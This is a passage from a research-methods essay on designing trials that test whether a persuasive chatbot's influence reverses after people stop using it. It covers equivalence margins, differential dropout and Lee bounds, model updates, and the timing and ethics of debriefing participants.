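The conclusion of an equivalence test depends on its bounds. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) notes that bounds are often difficult to justify and that the guarantee against false claims applies only to the bounds the researchers specified. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for setting bounds use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a poor rule here because it sets an easier standard for smaller studies. With 100 people per group, the bounds would be ±0.41 SD, which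 is wider than the immediate effect of 0.36 SD, so the influence could persist in full and still count as negligible.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend that researchers state and justify their bounds prominently. For reversibility, one reasonable choice is a quarter of the immediate effect found in earlier studies, or 0.09 SD in this example. If even a small shift would matter, as it might in a close election, the bounds should be narrower.

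The FDA guidance also warns that researchers have less incentive to be careful in a trial meant to show no difference than in one meant to show a difference, because careless work tends to hide differences. For example, a developer hoping to show that its chatbot's influence is reversible would benefit if participants hardly used the chatbot. The group that continues using it guards against this problem. If that group doesn't clearly differ from the never-exposed group on the same date, the trial has shown no influence to reverse, and a small residual effect in the group that stopped is not evidence of reversibility.

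### Dropout

People who leave a withdrawal trial are often those most affected by the withdrawal. In the milnacipran trial, 75% of patients who continued the drug completed the study, compared with 61% of those who switched to a placebo, and most of those who left had worsening symptoms as their reason. Likewise, the people most attached to a chatbot may quit the study when they lose it, and the results from the remaining participants will then make removal seem easier than it is.

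Draft FDA guidance on analysing trials distinguishes stopping the assigned treatment from leaving the trial. Someone assigned to stop using the chatbot who secretly goes back to it has stopped the treatment but is still in the trial. Researchers should keep surveying that person and keep them in their assigned group.

When dropout differs between groups, researchers can calculate how much it could have distorted the result. One method, developed by the economist David Lee, removes people from the group with more replies until both groups have the same response rate. Removing the people with the highest scores gives one bound on the effect, and removing those with the lowest gives the other. The method assumes that being in one group made some people more likely to reply and nobody less likely.

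Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break from ChatGPT. At the end, 85.9% of one group replied and 74.3% of the other. Equalising these rates means removing 13.6% of the larger set of replies. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the highest or lowest scores shifts that group's average by 0.25 SD. An estimated reduction in loneliness of 0.10 SD could then be anything from a reduction of 0.35 SD to an increase of 0.15 SD. These are extreme cases, and removing people separately at each level of baseline loneliness would narrow the range.

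Much smaller differences in dropout also matter when the effect is small. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. The same calculation gives a shift of about 0.055 SD in either direction, which is larger than the 0.05 SD residual effect researchers might be trying to detect at six months. Paying participants well for the last survey may therefore be a better use of money than recruiting more people.

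### Other things that can mislead

Participants who know that they have lost a chatbot may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, and no placebo can hide the loss. When studying persuasion, though, researchers can end the exposure without participants noticing if they keep the chatbot in place and delete its instruction to persuade. Velez and colleagues did this in their side experiment on social media. Comparing such a group with people who lose the chatbot altogether would separate the effect of ending the persuasion from the effect of losing the tool. It also helps if a different organisation runs the follow-up surveys and asks about many topics.

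Repeated surveys can affect the result. People may remember their earlier answers and stick to them, or think more about the four-day week because someone keeps asking. Researchers can test for this by randomly choosing some participants in every group to skip the surveys in between and answer only the last one.

Comparing groups on the same date removes the average effect of news. Dallery and colleagues give the example of a rise in cigarette prices during a stop-smoking programme, which could make the programme look effective if it had no control group. But if the government announces a trial of the four-day week, people who have heard the chatbot's arguments may react differently from people who haven't, and a control group doesn't remove that difference. Starting the protocol with a new set of participants every month or two would show whether the result depends on what was in the news.

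Model updates are harder to control, because companies decide when to change or withdraw their models. An update in week ten would alter the chatbot for people who continue using it, and researchers might mistake the update's effect for the effect of continued use. They can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which they can keep unchanged. Velez and colleagues used two named models and didn't edit the persuasive instruction once the trial had begun. When they had to add features to the platform, they added them for every group.

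Participants who stop using one chatbot may put the same questions to another. Zhao and colleagues blocked other AI services as well as ChatGPT for this reason. Blocking may be unnecessary in a test of persuasion, since people would also switch in ordinary life, but researchers should at least record what participants use instead.

### When to tell participants

Researchers who deceive people normally explain the deception as soon as possible. But this debriefing is also a correction, so doing it early conflicts with measuring how long the influence lasts without one.

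A partial solution is to choose a topic on which being misled does little harm, such as the four-day week. But people often care little about such topics, and influence over someone's health or marriage may last longer or be harder to undo.

Researchers can also restrict the chatbot to true claims, which leaves no falsehood to correct, though true claims can still mislead people. Such a trial would show how long AI influence lasts, but it might reveal little about false beliefs. To learn about those, researchers could study the removal of misconceptions that people already hold. Nobody needs to undo that change, so researchers can follow it for years.

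Participants can also agree in advance to a delayed explanation. The consent form could say that a chatbot may argue for one side, that the full explanation will come at the end and that anyone can ask for it earlier. This warning may make people harder to persuade, which would reduce the effect somewhat. Velez and colleagues accepted this drawback in their trial.

Researchers can shorten the average delay before the debriefing by randomising its date. In the group that stops, a quarter of the participants could learn the truth immediately and a quarter each after one, three and six months, each time just after a survey. The average delay would be two and a half months instead of six. The result at six months would be less precise, because only a quarter of the group would still not have been debriefed.

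Some people will need help before their date arrives. *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes arthritis trials in which children whose symptoms flared up after they stopped a drug could start taking it again. Researchers running a chatbot trial could write a similar rule in advance, so that anyone in serious distress gets the chatbot back, the full explanation or professional support. The researchers would still count that person in their original group, and could treat the need for help as an outcome. They should probably exclude people who depend heavily on an AI companion, even though the trial will then provide little evidence about such people.

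If the influence spreads, some friends in the trial who never used the chatbot will have changed their minds because of it. They agreed to answer surveys, and their consent form should also mention this possibility. Ordinary debriefing doesn't cover them, so the researchers need to debrief them too when the trial ends.
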